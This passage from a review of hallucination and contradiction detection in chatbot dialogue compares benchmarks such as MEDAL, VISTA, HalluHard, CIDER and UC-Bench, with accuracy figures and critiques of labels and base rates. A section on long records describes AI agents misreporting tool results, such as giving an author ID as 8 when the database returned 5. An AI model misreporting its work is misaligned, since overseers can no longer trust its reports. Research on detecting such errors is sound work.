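People can usually settle whether a statement about the world is true by looking it up, but a detector may have nothing to look it up in. Researchers use the terms "fact-checking" and "hallucination detection" for three different tasks, and a good score on one says little about the others. The bridge in turn 4 of the Lisbon conversation shows the difference:

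| Task | What the detector can use | What it decides | "The bridge opened in 1986" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging from memory | What the model learned in training | Whether the claim is true | Caught if the model learned the date 1966 |
| Checking against a reference text | A document that someone supplies | Whether the document supports the claim | Unsupported if the document gives no date, but so is 1966 |
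| Checking by search | Documents that the detector finds itself | Whether the evidence it finds supports the claim | Caught if the search finds a page with the date |

MEDAL and the 2023 test of GPT-3.5 both measured judgment from memory. DialFact measured judgment with evidence, which annotators supplied in some tests and a program retrieved in others.

Current models are most reliable at checking claims against a short reference text. In the best test of this, GPT-5 identified 87% of the claims that the evidence didn't verify, and 93% of the claims it flagged were indeed unverified. With search, models are good at checking whether a cited source exists but less reliable at judging whether it supports the claim, though this was tested on only about 120 claims. When relying on memory, even the leading models of 2026 miss many altered details or flag correct ones as wrong.

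Facts can also go out of date, which affects all three tasks. Suppose the chatbot had told Dana to follow the rain with Dark Sky, a weather app that no longer operates. A model relying only on its training might approve this advice because most of the reviews it was trained on were written while the app still worked. A detector using an old travel guide as its reference text would correctly label the advice verified, because the guide supports it. A search could return news of the closure or one of the old reviews. Test labels also go out of date, so a test can score a correct answer as wrong if the fact changed after the annotators finished.

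### Judging from memory

In MEDAL, the best judges were nearly as good as people at finding dialogues with false statements, though both human annotators beat the best model by a statistically significant margin. Mendonça and colleagues report that the annotators agreed on this label in more than 95% of cases. The dialogues were casual conversations, which may rarely depend on obscure details.

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test. Language models planted errors in Wikipedia passages and in answers to factual questions, in English and Chinese. Fourteen other models then had to determine whether each text contained an error, quote the error and correct it. A model could also answer "uncertain" for half a mark. The test sets were balanced, so a model would score about 50% by guessing or by always answering "uncertain".

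The table shows English results for seven of the models without search. The fourth column, calculated from the published figures, excludes "uncertain" answers. The last column measures how well each model located the planted errors.

| Model | Accuracy | Answered "uncertain" | Accuracy when it gave a verdict | F1 for locating errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 16.6% | 92% | 0.73 |
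| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 0.9% | 82% | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 8.5% | 74% | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 15.8% | 75% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65.3% | 55.6% | 84% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-235B | 61.8% | 27.1% | 66% | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8% | 1.6% | 55% | 0.24 |

When GPT-5 Mini gave a verdict, it was right more often than the larger GPT-5.4, but it gave one less than half the time. Its low overall score therefore comes largely from missing verdicts. That might suit a system that passes doubtful turns to a person, but not one that has to decide every turn itself.

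Qiu and colleagues also varied how easy the alterations were to notice. For example, an obvious alteration changed an Israeli music duo from Tel Aviv into a Norwegian duo from Reykjavik. A moderate one made an Indian actress Bangladeshi, and a subtle one moved a song from 1941 to 1942 and shortened its chart run from 29 weeks to 28. Averaged over the models, recall was 87.5% for obvious alterations, 76.7% for moderate ones and 81.6% for subtle ones.

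Oddly, the models found subtle alterations more often than moderate ones, possibly because the subtle texts contained more to notice. The published subtle example has five altered details and an invented magazine citation, while the obvious example has three altered details. The degree describes how believable each change is, so it doesn't measure the difficulty of the whole passage.

These recall figures also make the models look better than they were, because the models raised many false alarms. Accuracy averaged about 65% across the models and both languages. On a balanced test set, that accuracy and a recall of about 82% imply a specificity of about 48%. If each "uncertain" counts as half a false alarm, the models doubted roughly half of the texts that had nothing wrong with them.

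Models handled invented subjects differently. Qiu and colleagues wrote encyclopedia-style passages about things that don't exist, such as a "Kingdom of Virell". In English, Gemini 3.1 Pro approved none of them, answering "uncertain" for 93% and flagging the other 7%. Its official recall is 53% because "uncertain" earns half a mark, although doubt seems a reasonable response to an unfamiliar subject. This part of the test contained no real subjects, so it can't show whether a model would be just as doubtful about a real but obscure place.

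A related experiment suggests that models have more trouble with obscure facts. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models about little-known artworks and research papers, some real and some invented. The models declined to answer more often when the work was invented and made up details more often when it was real. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has usually learned a little about an obscure real work, enough to encourage a guess.

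If detection from memory depends on what a model knows, models that write fewer false statements should also be better at finding them. In Chinese, Qiu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 across the 14 models between the accuracy of the descriptions a model wrote and its ability to locate planted errors. Longer reasoning can help a model use knowledge it already has. In one example, a Qwen3 model recalled that webOS belongs to LG and that Samsung uses Tizen, and so caught the false claim that Samsung televisions run webOS.

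None of these texts were dialogue turns, and language models deliberately inserted the errors. The ranking of the tested models probably also holds for errors that models make by accident, since accuracy in English correlated at 0.95 with accuracy on a smaller set of such errors. But a dialogue turn is often shorter than an encyclopedia passage and may refer to its subject only as "it" or "he", so scores on dialogue could be quite different.

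### Checking one turn with VISTA

VISTA, which checks turns against a reference text, deals with such references before it checks anything. In a conversation that Lewis and colleagues use as an example, a user mentions Elvis Presley, and the chatbot replies that people called him the king of rock and roll. Later, the chatbot says that "the songs were pretty good" for him to have earned that title, and compares him with Michael Jackson, the king of pop. The reference text for this later turn is about Michael Jackson. VISTA processes the turn in four steps:

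1. **Extract the claims.** A language model reads the turn with the earlier dialogue and lists everything the turn states or takes for granted. It needs the dialogue to replace "him" with Elvis Presley. The result includes the claims that Elvis was the king of rock and roll and that Michael Jackson was the king of pop.
2. **Verify each claim.** The model compares each claim with the reference text and with the store of claims from earlier turns. The text supports the claim about Michael Jackson. It doesn't mention Elvis, but the store contains the chatbot's earlier statement about him, so both claims are verified.
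3. **Sort the rest.** The model gives a reason for each claim that it couldn't verify. If step 1 also extracted the remark about good songs, it would count as an opinion and therefore as out of scope. Without the store, the claim about Elvis would also fail verification, and the model would label it "lacking evidence".
4. **Update the store.** VISTA keeps the verified and out-of-scope claims for later turns and discards the others.

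The store can also preserve mistakes. If the model wrongly verified the claim that the Lisbon bridge opened in 1986, the store would support that date when the chatbot repeated it. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that early errors can spread this way. The method is also slow, taking 10 seconds to 3 minutes per dialogue when it has to check every chatbot turn.

### VISTA compared with simpler methods

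Lewis and colleagues compared VISTA with two other ways of using the same models. One was a single-prompt judge, which receives the conversation, the reference text and the target turn and decides whether the turn is faithful to the text. The other was FActScore, a 2023 method that also splits text into claims but checks each against the document without using the dialogue. These are the accuracies for GPT-5 on four sets of dialogues with human labels:

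| Benchmark | Turns | VISTA | FActScore | Single-prompt judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIS | 500 | 60.2% | 59.2% | 57.4% |
| BEGIN | 500 | 87.2% | 71.0% | 70.0% |
| FaithDial | 2,229 | 79.5% | 67.0% | 64.7% |
| FADE | 639 | 63.4% | 59.9% | 59.5% |

The differences on AIS are not statistically significant. The size of GPT-5's lead on FaithDial is uncertain, because the counts behind the significance tests don't match these scores. The counts imply a lead of about 6.5 percentage points over the judge and 4 over FActScore, instead of 15 and 12.5. On AIS, they even put VISTA behind both. The tests may have used a different run of GPT-5.

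GPT-4o's results are more trustworthy on this point because its counts on FaithDial match its scores exactly. With GPT-4o, VISTA was 80.0% accurate, compared with 62.8% for FActScore and 60.4% for the judge. Some smaller open models gained even more from VISTA. With Qwen3-32B, accuracy on FaithDial was 35.9% for the judge and 75.7% for VISTA.

Part of VISTA's lead over the judge may come from the judge's prompt. The benchmarks count a turn as unverifiable if anything in it goes beyond the reference text, including an opinion, and Lewis and colleagues scored VISTA by the same rule. The judge's published prompt covers only unsupported *factual* claims, so a judge that followed it would accept a harmless opinion and be marked wrong.

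VISTA's prompts also contained worked examples, and the judge's did not. To see which parts of VISTA mattered, Lewis and colleagues removed them one at a time, using DeepSeek-V3 on FaithDial:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full VISTA | 81.7% |
| Without the stored claims | 81.7% |
| Without the earlier dialogue in step 1 | 77.2% |
| Without worked examples | 70.2% |
| FActScore | 63.8% |
| Single-prompt judge | 55.5% |

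Removing the examples lowered accuracy more than removing any other part, but VISTA without them still beat the judge by almost 15 points. Splitting the turn into claims may explain some of that lead, though no test isolated its effect. Removing the earlier dialogue lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, probably because many claims make no sense without the names it supplies. Removing the store made no difference to accuracy here, since the reference text alone was enough to check most of the claims. Cases like the one about Elvis are rare in FaithDial.

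### How far the labels limit the scores

Lewis and colleagues had a sample of 227 turns relabelled. The new annotators disagreed with the original labels 26.4% of the time, usually because they were stricter. In six cases, though, they used the earlier dialogue to verify a turn that the original annotators had rejected. One of these turns describes the breakthrough of "the EDM-pop duo", which a reader can check only by knowing that the previous chatbot turn was about the Chainsmokers.

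The 26.4% figure understates the disagreement. Most turns were unverifiable under either set of labels, so the two sets would often match by chance. The kappa between them, calculated from the published counts, is only 0.35. A checker that agreed perfectly with the new labels would score 73.6% against the old ones, so it is hard to say whether a score of 63% on FADE reflects a weak checker or questionable labels.

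The sample may exaggerate the problem because Lewis and colleagues deliberately included extra contradictions and refusals to answer. The new annotators also started from a list of claims that a model had extracted, so they may have examined each turn more closely than the original annotators did.

VISTA with GPT-5 classified 92.5% of the turns correctly according to the new labels, but calling every turn unverifiable would have been right 83.3% of the time. The results for individual claims are better evidence because the two classes are nearly equal in size. Annotators verified 418 of the 888 claims and left 470 unverified. GPT-5 left 411 of those 470 unverified, a recall of 87%, and it failed to verify only 33 of the 418 claims that annotators had verified. Its precision was therefore 93% and its F1 for unverified claims was 0.90.

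These figures are the strongest evidence that a current model can check facts against a text it receives. But the reference texts were short, and GPT-5 approved 41 of the 213 claims that lacked evidence, or almost one in five.

### Unsupported claims and false claims

A claim without support may still be true, as when the chatbot gives the bridge's real opening date but the guidebook gives none. If the guidebook misprinted the date as 1986, though, the checker should mark the chatbot's false claim as supported.

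Reported error rates depend heavily on the definition used. Of the 888 claims, 53% were not verified, 25% were factual claims that lacked evidence or conflicted with it, and 0.9% conflicted with the evidence. None of these figures is the share of claims that were false, though someone could call any of them the "hallucination rate". Finding the share of false claims would require checking those that lacked evidence against other sources.

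Models also find it hard to separate the two cases. GPT-5 labelled 28 claims as contradicted by the evidence, but the annotators agreed with only six of these. The others included 11 claims that lacked evidence and eight that the evidence supported. The test was small, with only eight contradicted claims, but it suggests that a developer should be careful about relying on a model's label to tell users that a source contradicts a statement.

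FineDialFact, a 2025 benchmark by Chen, Li and colleagues, also checks dialogue one claim at a time. Its "not enough information" label separates unsupported claims from refuted ones. But as Lewis and colleagues point out, the label also covers opinions. "I love the view from that bridge" and "the bridge has six lanes" could therefore receive the same label, although only the second needs a source.

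### Checking against a long record

The evidence can also be a long record of what happened. In the second part of their test, Qiu and colleagues gave models records of AI agents carrying out tasks, including the user's request, the agent's reasoning and the results from its tools. An agent might misreport a result, as when a database returned an author's ID number as 5 and the agent gave it as 8. A model can catch this error without outside knowledge because the correct number is in the record.

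The models nevertheless did badly. GPT-5.4 had the best English result, at 72.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Chinese result, at 64.6%. The other 13 models scored between 45% and 55% in Chinese, about what guessing would achieve. Planning errors were harder to detect than misreported results or wrong tool calls.

Faulty labels can explain only some of this. When people inspected a sample, they confirmed 92% of the planted errors in English and 84% in Chinese. The task also differs from VISTA's in several ways, including that the model has to search a whole record for a possible error instead of checking one claim that someone has already extracted. Good results with a paragraph of evidence therefore don't show that a model will be reliable with a long transcript.

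### Checking by search

A detector that searches for evidence must first find the right document, which was the weak point for the trained classifiers on DialFact. Language models can write new queries when a search fails, and HalluHard uses this ability.

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to measure how often models make unsupported claims in conversations about law, research, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation has three questions, and the model must cite a source for every factual claim. For the first three subjects, a checker based on GPT-5 Mini then does the following:

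1. It extracts claims that have both a cited source and some content attributed to that source.
2. It searches the web for each claim, in up to five rounds of five results. After each round, the model decides whether it has enough evidence or needs a different query.
3. It opens the most promising pages and PDFs and selects the passages closest to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the content. The claim counts as a hallucination if either answer is no. If the checker can't decide, it hands the claim to a model that can browse the web freely.

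A source can be real without supporting the claim it is cited for. In one example, a model correctly cites the paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but says the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. SAFE, an earlier checker, reads only the short extracts that a search engine displays, which may not include the sentence needed to check the claim.

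To test the checker, two postgraduate students extracted and labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. They had to understand the papers first, and the work took about ten hours. The table shows how often each checker agreed with the labels they settled on:

| Comparison | Does the source exist as described? | Does it support the content? |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
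| HalluHard's checker with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All three checkers judged whether sources exist about as well as people did. HalluHard's checker was the best at judging content and cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model, but its lead of 3 percentage points is only about four claims. The figures are also raw agreement, and Fan and colleagues don't report how many of these claims were unsupported. If most were, a checker could reach high agreement by rejecting nearly everything.

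When Claude Opus 4.5 answered research questions with web search, 7% of its claims had a faulty reference, but 29.5% had content that the source didn't support. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search, the figures were 6.4% and 51.6%. Checking only that the sources exist is easier, but it would have missed most of these problems. As with VISTA, though, an unsupported claim may be true, for instance if the model remembered a fact correctly but cited the wrong paper.

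For programming, Fan and colleagues had the checker read each answer as a whole. An answer may define a function and then use it. A search for that function alone would find nothing, because the function is defined only in the answer, and this would produce a false alarm.

Search can also improve a detector that otherwise works from memory. When Qiu and colleagues gave search results to five Qwen3 models, the models detected, located and corrected more of the planted errors. Search generally helped more than longer reasoning did. But the stronger models gained only a little, and the weaker ones could still do worse than the leading models did without search. Poor search results explain some of this, but a model also has to recognise which result is relevant.

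### Checking against a database or a procedure

A chatbot that books restaurants usually uses a database, so a program can check some of what the chatbot says. *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs* (Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini, 2026) treats such a conversation as a set of constraints. In the paper's example, the database has two Spanish restaurants and one Lebanese restaurant, Beirut. The chatbot says there are three Spanish restaurants and then recommends Beirut to a user who asked for Spanish food.

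GPT-4o first picks out the values in the conversation, such as "three", "Spanish" and "cheap". A program turns them into constraints. For example, a stated number must match the database, and the cuisine the chatbot offers must match the one the user asked for. A constraint solver then searches for versions of the conversation whose values satisfy every constraint. If the original isn't among them, the solver finds the closest one. Here, it would change "three" to "two" and replace the Lebanese restaurant with Taberna, which is cheap and Spanish.

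On 108 conversations, half of them with planted errors, the method classified 75.9% correctly. When the values came from the dataset's annotations instead of GPT-4o, it reached 91.6%, so most of the mistakes came from GPT-4o misreading the conversation and not from the logic. Both scores may be somewhat too high, because Labruna and colleagues had removed about 10% of the original conversations as faulty and had used the solver to help find them. They didn't test a language model that simply read the conversation and the database, so it is unclear how much the solver adds.

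A conversation can also go wrong without any false statement. Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026), in *DIALFORK*, call this procedural hallucination. For instance, an agent that should ask which apartment a caller wants to view might ask for the caller's name again, or start promoting shared housing. Burdisso and colleagues generated 2,134 conversations that follow a set procedure, plus 16 altered versions of each in which the agent departs from it at a known turn.

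Five open models then had to find the turn where each conversation first went off track. The table compares their results with and without a description of the procedure:

| Measure | Without the procedure | With the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the correct turn | 4.5–6.5 turns | 1.8–2.6 turns |
| Altered conversations flagged | 72–83% | 93–97% |
| Correct conversations flagged | 10–30% | 17–82% |

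The description helped the models find departures, but it made most of them more likely to report departures that weren't there. Llama 3.3 70B located the departures best, and it flagged 94% of the altered conversations and 21% of the correct ones. At those rates, if 5% of a company's real conversations went off track, only about one in five of the model's flags would be correct.

A much simpler method did about as well without a written procedure. Burdisso and colleagues grouped similar turns and counted which groups usually followed one another in correct conversations. By flagging unlikely sequences, the method detected 93–95% of the altered conversations and located the change to within about two turns, with false alarms on 12–16% of the correct ones. It can also raise an alarm during the conversation, while the language models needed the complete conversation. However, it needs correct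 conversations to learn from, and one model generated all the test conversations, so real callers and agents are likely to be less predictable.

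## Self-contradiction, and how to tell it from a change of mind

A detector can check for self-contradictions using only the conversation, since both of the conflicting statements are in it. But a conflict isn't always an error. If the chatbot in Lisbon had said in turn 8, "I was wrong earlier, I did live here once", that would have been an explicit revision of what it said in turn 2, and a detector should not flag it. Most test data can't show whether a detector handles revisions correctly, because the error-free examples are ordinary turns in which nobody revises anything.

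### Three datasets from 2024

Three large collections of contradictions appeared in 2024, differing mainly in their source. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues*, used GPT-3.5 to write contradictions. Zhang and colleagues had annotators write them for CIDER, their Chinese dataset. Sato and colleagues collected contradictions that chatbots produced while answering questions.

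| Who wrote the contradictions | Contradictory examples | Error-free examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6,130 English dialogues | 6,257 dialogues from two older collections |
| Annotators (CIDER) | 27,180 Chinese dialogues | Original turns from the same conversations |
| Eight chatbots | 10,503 English replies | 17,271 replies by the same chatbots |

Wen's team gave GPT-3.5 everyday topics from Wikipedia and had it write short dialogues in which a chatbot contradicts itself, and explain each contradiction. In one example, the chatbot says it can't handle even mildly spicy food. In its next turn, it calls spicy food a guilty pleasure that it eats almost every day.

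Five open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters classified the dialogues in a test set, 47% of which contained a contradiction. Their accuracy ranged from 34% to 64%. Llama 3 8B found 96% of the contradictions, but the published scores imply that it also flagged more than 80% of the ordinary dialogues. After training on about 9,700 labelled dialogues, four of the models reached 95–97% accuracy.

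The scores after training may be misleading. GPT-3.5 wrote all the contradictory dialogues and people wrote the ordinary ones, so a model could do well just by recognising GPT-3.5's style. BERT and RoBERTa, two older and much smaller models, reached only 67–68%, so if style did give the answer away, not every model learned to use it. Having GPT-3.5 write the ordinary dialogues too would have ruled this out.

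A model can also give the correct verdict without finding the contradiction. Llama 2 7B answered that the dialogue about spicy food contained a contradiction, but it described the wrong one, saying that the chatbot had recommended spicy dishes it couldn't eat itself. Before training, Vicuna 7B flagged 79% of the contradictions, but only 16% of its explanations were similar enough to the reference explanations to count as valid. Training raised this share to 83%. Part of that gain may be stylistic, because Wen and colleagues found that the untrained models often padded their explanations with irrelevant text, which lowered the similarity.

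Some of the labels are debatable. In one dialogue, a speaker finds heavy metal too noisy and aggressive, then agrees that it has energy and passion. Wen and colleagues treat this as a contradiction, but someone can dislike a style of music and still admire its energy.

CIDER's annotators continued existing conversations with a turn that conflicted with something the same speaker had said. Zhang and colleagues told them not to simply negate the earlier statement. For instance, if the speaker had said they went to the supermarket yesterday, the new turn might say they had stayed at home for the past four days. The annotators also explained each conflict and wrote a reply in which the other speaker asks about it, such as "So were you home yesterday or did you go to the supermarket?"

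Zhang and colleagues tested the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 alongside a RoBERTa classifier trained on CIDER. In one task, the model read the whole dialogue, and in the other it read only two turns by the same speaker.

| Model | Whole dialogue: precision | Recall | F1 | Two turns: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on CIDER | 89.4% | 91.6% | 0.905 | 76.2% | 69.3% | 0.726 |
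| GPT-4 | 68.8% | 82.1% | 0.748 | 49.9% | 76.2% | 0.603 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.2% | 84.9% | 0.684 | 42.0% | 79.0% | 0.548 |

The F1 scores for the two tasks aren't comparable, because half of the dialogues but only 29% of the pairs contained a contradiction. Flagging everything would have scored 0.453 on the pairs and 0.667 on the dialogues, where GPT-3.5 did barely better. Both GPT models found most of the contradictions in the dialogues, but GPT-4 also flagged about 37% of the consistent dialogues and GPT-3.5 about 63%.

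RoBERTa's lead on whole dialogues is less impressive than it looks. Annotators wrote the last turn of the contradictory dialogues, while the consistent ones ended with an original turn, so the classifier could partly learn to tell the two kinds of writing apart. That would help explain why its F1 fell to 0.23 on CDConv.

GPT-4 did well when asked to resolve a contradiction by writing a clarifying question. It succeeded for 92 of 100 pairs and for 79 of 100 dialogues, where it had to find the conflicting statements itself. This suggests that GPT-4 could usually locate a contradiction when there was one, and that its main weakness was reporting contradictions where there were none.

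### Contradictions that chatbots made themselves

Sato and colleagues looked for conversations that ended with a follow-up question about something a speaker had said, and had eight chatbots answer as that speaker. In one conversation, the speaker says they hurt a toe doing ballet, and the other person asks whether they practise often. One chatbot answered, "I don't do ballet myself", and claimed to have been watching a performance.

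Sato and colleagues had three people judge each reply. They counted a reply as contradictory if at least two people saw a contradiction and as consistent if none did, and they left out replies that only one person flagged. Judging from the published counts, they left out about 7,000 replies, a fifth of the total. Chance-corrected agreement among the three was 0.41 to 0.47, so doubtful cases were common. A detector that does well on the remaining replies may therefore do worse in real conversations.

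Older chatbots produced most of the contradictions. ChatGPT produced only 113 of the 10,503, and 3% of its replies in the dataset contained one, compared with 58% of BlenderBot 2's.

A classifier trained on DECODE's human-written contradictions was 95% accurate on DECODE but only 54–66% accurate on the chatbots' replies. Training on replies from the other seven chatbots raised accuracy to 69–80%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to DECODE, because Sato and colleagues used a DECODE classifier to collect the replies. Each chatbot generated many candidates, and the final reply came from those the classifier scored as most likely to be contradictory, so even the consistent replies had relatively high scores. On Nie and colleagues' human-bot conversations, which were not selected this way, a classifier trained on all of DECODE was 83% accurate, compared with 79% for one trained on chatbot replies.

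In 2026, Lewis and colleagues gave newer models 500 of Sato's dialogues, half of them contradictory. They compared a single prompt with VISTA, their method of checking a turn claim by claim, and ran VISTA both with and without the dialogue in the checking steps. These are the F1 scores:

| Model | Single prompt | VISTA without the dialogue | VISTA with the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.891 | 0.249 | 0.861 |
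| GPT-4o | 0.745 | 0.727 | 0.820 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.712 | 0.606 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.650 | 0.346 | 0.727 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.670 | 0.016 | 0.427 |

With a single prompt, GPT-4o missed 36% of the contradictions, although it had come close to human accuracy on self-contradictions in the 2024 rerun. GPT-5 missed 13%. Llama scored 0.670 by flagging almost every dialogue, barely more than the 0.667 it would have scored by flagging all 500.

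Without the dialogue, VISTA compares each new claim only with its store of the speaker's earlier claims. Lewis and colleagues give the example of a speaker who says in one turn that a brother lives out of town and in another that a brother lives in the city. Out of context, the claims don't conflict, because the speaker might have two brothers, but in the conversation both are clearly about the same one. Splitting a turn into claims removes the clues that connect them, such as the question the second claim answers.

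GPT-5 was far more affected than GPT-4o, and its recall fell to 15%. VISTA's label definitions may be part of the reason. They suit chatbots that answer from documents, but Sato's dialogues have no reference texts and are mostly about personal experiences, which VISTA treats as out of scope. A model that applied these definitions strictly would rarely label anything "contradicted", even if it detected a conflict.

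When the checking steps included the dialogue, removing the store of earlier claims lowered GPT-5's F1 only from 0.861 to 0.851, but lowered DeepSeek-V3's from 0.727 to 0.500. The store seems to help models that have trouble finding the relevant statement in the conversation, while GPT-5 did at least as well with one simple prompt.

### The same detector when contradictions are rare

In this test, GPT-5 found 217 of the 250 contradictions (a recall of 86.8%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 250 consistent dialogues, or 8%. Its precision was 91.6%, but that figure depends on half of the dialogues being contradictory. For a base rate b, recall r and false-alarm rate f (1 minus specificity):

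precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The table applies GPT-5's recall and false-alarm rate to 1,000 turns at three base rates:

| Base rate | Contradictions | Found | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 434 | 40 | 91.6% | 0.89 |
| 6% | 60 | 52 | 75 | 41% | 0.56 |
| 1% | 10 | 9 | 79 | 10% | 0.18 |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. Precision falls because there are fewer contradictions to find and more harmless turns to flag by mistake. For 90% of its flags to be correct at a base rate of 1%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 8% to about 0.1%.

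The lower base rates are more realistic. Annotators found self-contradictions in about 6% of the ABC-Eval turns and contradictions in 4.3% of the chatbot turns that Nie and colleagues collected. At 4.3%, GPT-5's rates would give a precision of 33%, not far above the 24% that the DECODE classifier achieved on those turns in 2020. GPT-5 would find more contradictions, though. Newer chatbots probably contradict themselves less often. ChatGPT's 3% came from questions that tend to provoke contradictions, so a rate of 1% or lower is plausible in ordinary conversation.

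These precision figures are rough. With 20 false alarms in 250 dialogues, the true false-alarm rate for similar dialogues could reasonably be anywhere from 5% to 12%, which would put precision between about 32% and 52% at a 6% base rate. The rate could also differ in other conversations. The test left out replies that one person had found contradictory, and these would probably cause more false alarms. But a classifier had flagged the test's consistent replies as suspicious, whereas many everyday turns are greetings or questions that contradict nothing, so everyday conversation could also produce fewer false alarms.

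A precision of 41% can be useful if someone checks the flags. At a base rate of 6%, a reviewer would read about 127 flagged turns instead of 1,000 and still see 52 of the 60 contradictions. But if a chatbot interrupted the conversation at every flag, most of the interruptions would be mistaken.

### Users who change what they ask for

Users can also say things that don't fit together. Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue*, built a benchmark called UC-Bench to test whether models notice when a user's new request conflicts with an earlier one. It sorts the user's latest turn into three categories:

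- **Normal dialogue**: the turn is compatible with everything the user still wants, or starts an unrelated task.
- **Explicit revision**: the user changes or cancels an earlier requirement, either with words such as "change it to" or just by stating a replacement.
- **Implicit conflict**: the new requirement doesn't fit an earlier one that still applies, and the user gives no sign of wanting to change it.

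In one example, a user asks a chatbot for a relaxing weekend trip with their wife and children, in quiet, uncrowded places that the children can enjoy too. The user then asks it to add a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. Wang and colleagues call this an implicit conflict, because the trip was meant to suit children and the new activities are for adults. If the user had written "Forget the kids, make it a trip for two", the change would have been an explicit revision.

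Implicit conflicts were hard to find in real conversations. Wang and colleagues narrowed 4,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with ChatGPT, to the 152 that seemed most suitable. Annotators could not reliably identify any implicit conflicts among the users' final turns. If 2% of such turns had been implicit conflicts, the chance of finding none would have been about 5%.

The annotators therefore wrote new final turns themselves. These had to sound natural, change as little as possible and avoid words that signal a change of plan. Three other people reviewed each draft, and at least two had to approve it. The preliminary subset has 100 dialogues in Chinese and English, with 60 implicit conflicts, 20 explicit revisions and 20 normal turns. The full benchmark adds dialogues from two other collections, for a total of 300 dialogues and 127 implicit conflicts. The dialogues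 average about three exchanges, so UC-Bench doesn't test conflicts between statements hundreds of turns apart.

### Noticing a conflict and labelling one

Wang and colleagues tested 16 models on the preliminary subset in two ways. In the first test, the model received a conversation ending in an implicit conflict and replied to the user. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then judged whether the reply recognised the conflict. In the second, the tested model received the three definitions and chose a category. On average, the models recognised 19.8% of the implicit conflicts when replying and identified 25.0% when classifying.

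The table shows three of the leading models and a small one, Qwen3.5-4B, before and after special training. The first three columns give the share of implicit conflicts found. The last column gives the average F1 score across the three categories.

| Model | Replying (60 conflicts) | Classifying (same 60) | Classifying, full benchmark (127) | Average F1, full benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% | 0.656 |
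| GPT-5.5 | 30.0% | 11.7% | 11.0% | 0.505 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 31.7% | 53.3% | 55.1% | 0.723 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 11.7% | 8.3% | 12.6% | 0.460 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained | not reported | 77.0% | 84.1% | 0.810 |

Kimi K2.6 was the best classifier of the 16 general models. The models' main mistake was to label implicit conflicts as normal dialogue. They handled normal turns and explicit revisions much better. Average recall for these two categories on the full benchmark, calculated from the published scores, was about 80% for Claude Opus 4.8 and about 85% for GPT-5.5. This is some evidence that models can recognise a change of mind when the user states it.

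Asking a model to look for conflicts didn't always help. Five of the 16 models found more conflicts when replying than when classifying. The difference was largest for GPT-5.5, which recognised 18 of the 60 conflicts in its replies but labelled only 7 as conflicts. In at least 11 cases, it mentioned a problem to the user but didn't choose the label "implicit conflict" when asked to classify the requests. It may have considered them awkward but compatible.

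The results for replies also depend on the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which found only 11.7% of the conflicts when it took the classification test. Deciding whether a reply mentions a conflict is easier, but a judge that often misses conflicts might also miss a subtle reference to one.

Models that were better at classification also tended to notice more conflicts when replying. The correlation across the 16 models was 0.72, so differences in classification accounted for only about half of the variation in noticing. A developer who wants a chatbot to ask about conflicts can't rely on its classification score alone.

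### How a small model beat Claude Opus 4.8

Qwen3.5-4B has only 4 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues trained it on 2,487 synthetic examples, which DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced from other WildChat conversations in four steps:

1. Decide whether the conversation has a clear task with lasting requirements, such as writing or planning.
2. List the requirements that still apply, including those the user only implies. The trip with children, for instance, implies family-friendly activities.
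3. Choose one requirement, invent a new one that conflicts with it, and write a natural follow-up that implies the new one without announcing a change. The conflict might concern the audience, tone or purpose of the task.
4. Check that the two requirements really conflict, that the follow-up expresses the new one, and that the label still holds when the whole conversation is taken into account.

The pipeline also produced explicit revisions and took normal turns from the original conversations. In a final training stage, the model received an extra reward for identifying the two conflicting requirements as well as the right category.

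When Wang and colleagues changed the fourth step to check only the finished dialogue instead of the requirements behind it, the share of implicit conflicts in UC-Bench that the trained model found fell from 84% to 24%. Unreliable labels in the training data had removed most of the benefit of training.

The trained model's advantage over Claude Opus 4.8 came almost entirely from implicit conflicts. Its average recall for the other two categories was about 79%, close to Opus's 80%. But Wang and colleagues don't report precision for implicit conflicts separately, so it isn't clear how often the model would interrupt a user who had made an ordinary request. If conflicts are as rare as they were in WildChat, even a modest rate of false alarms would produce more wrong interruptions than useful ones.

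The small model had been trained on thousands of examples that followed the benchmark's definitions, whereas Opus had only been given the definitions. Some of what the small model learned may be how Wang and colleagues distinguish an unusual request from a conflict, so the result also doesn't mean that the small model understands users better than Opus does.

### Why the scores are so far apart

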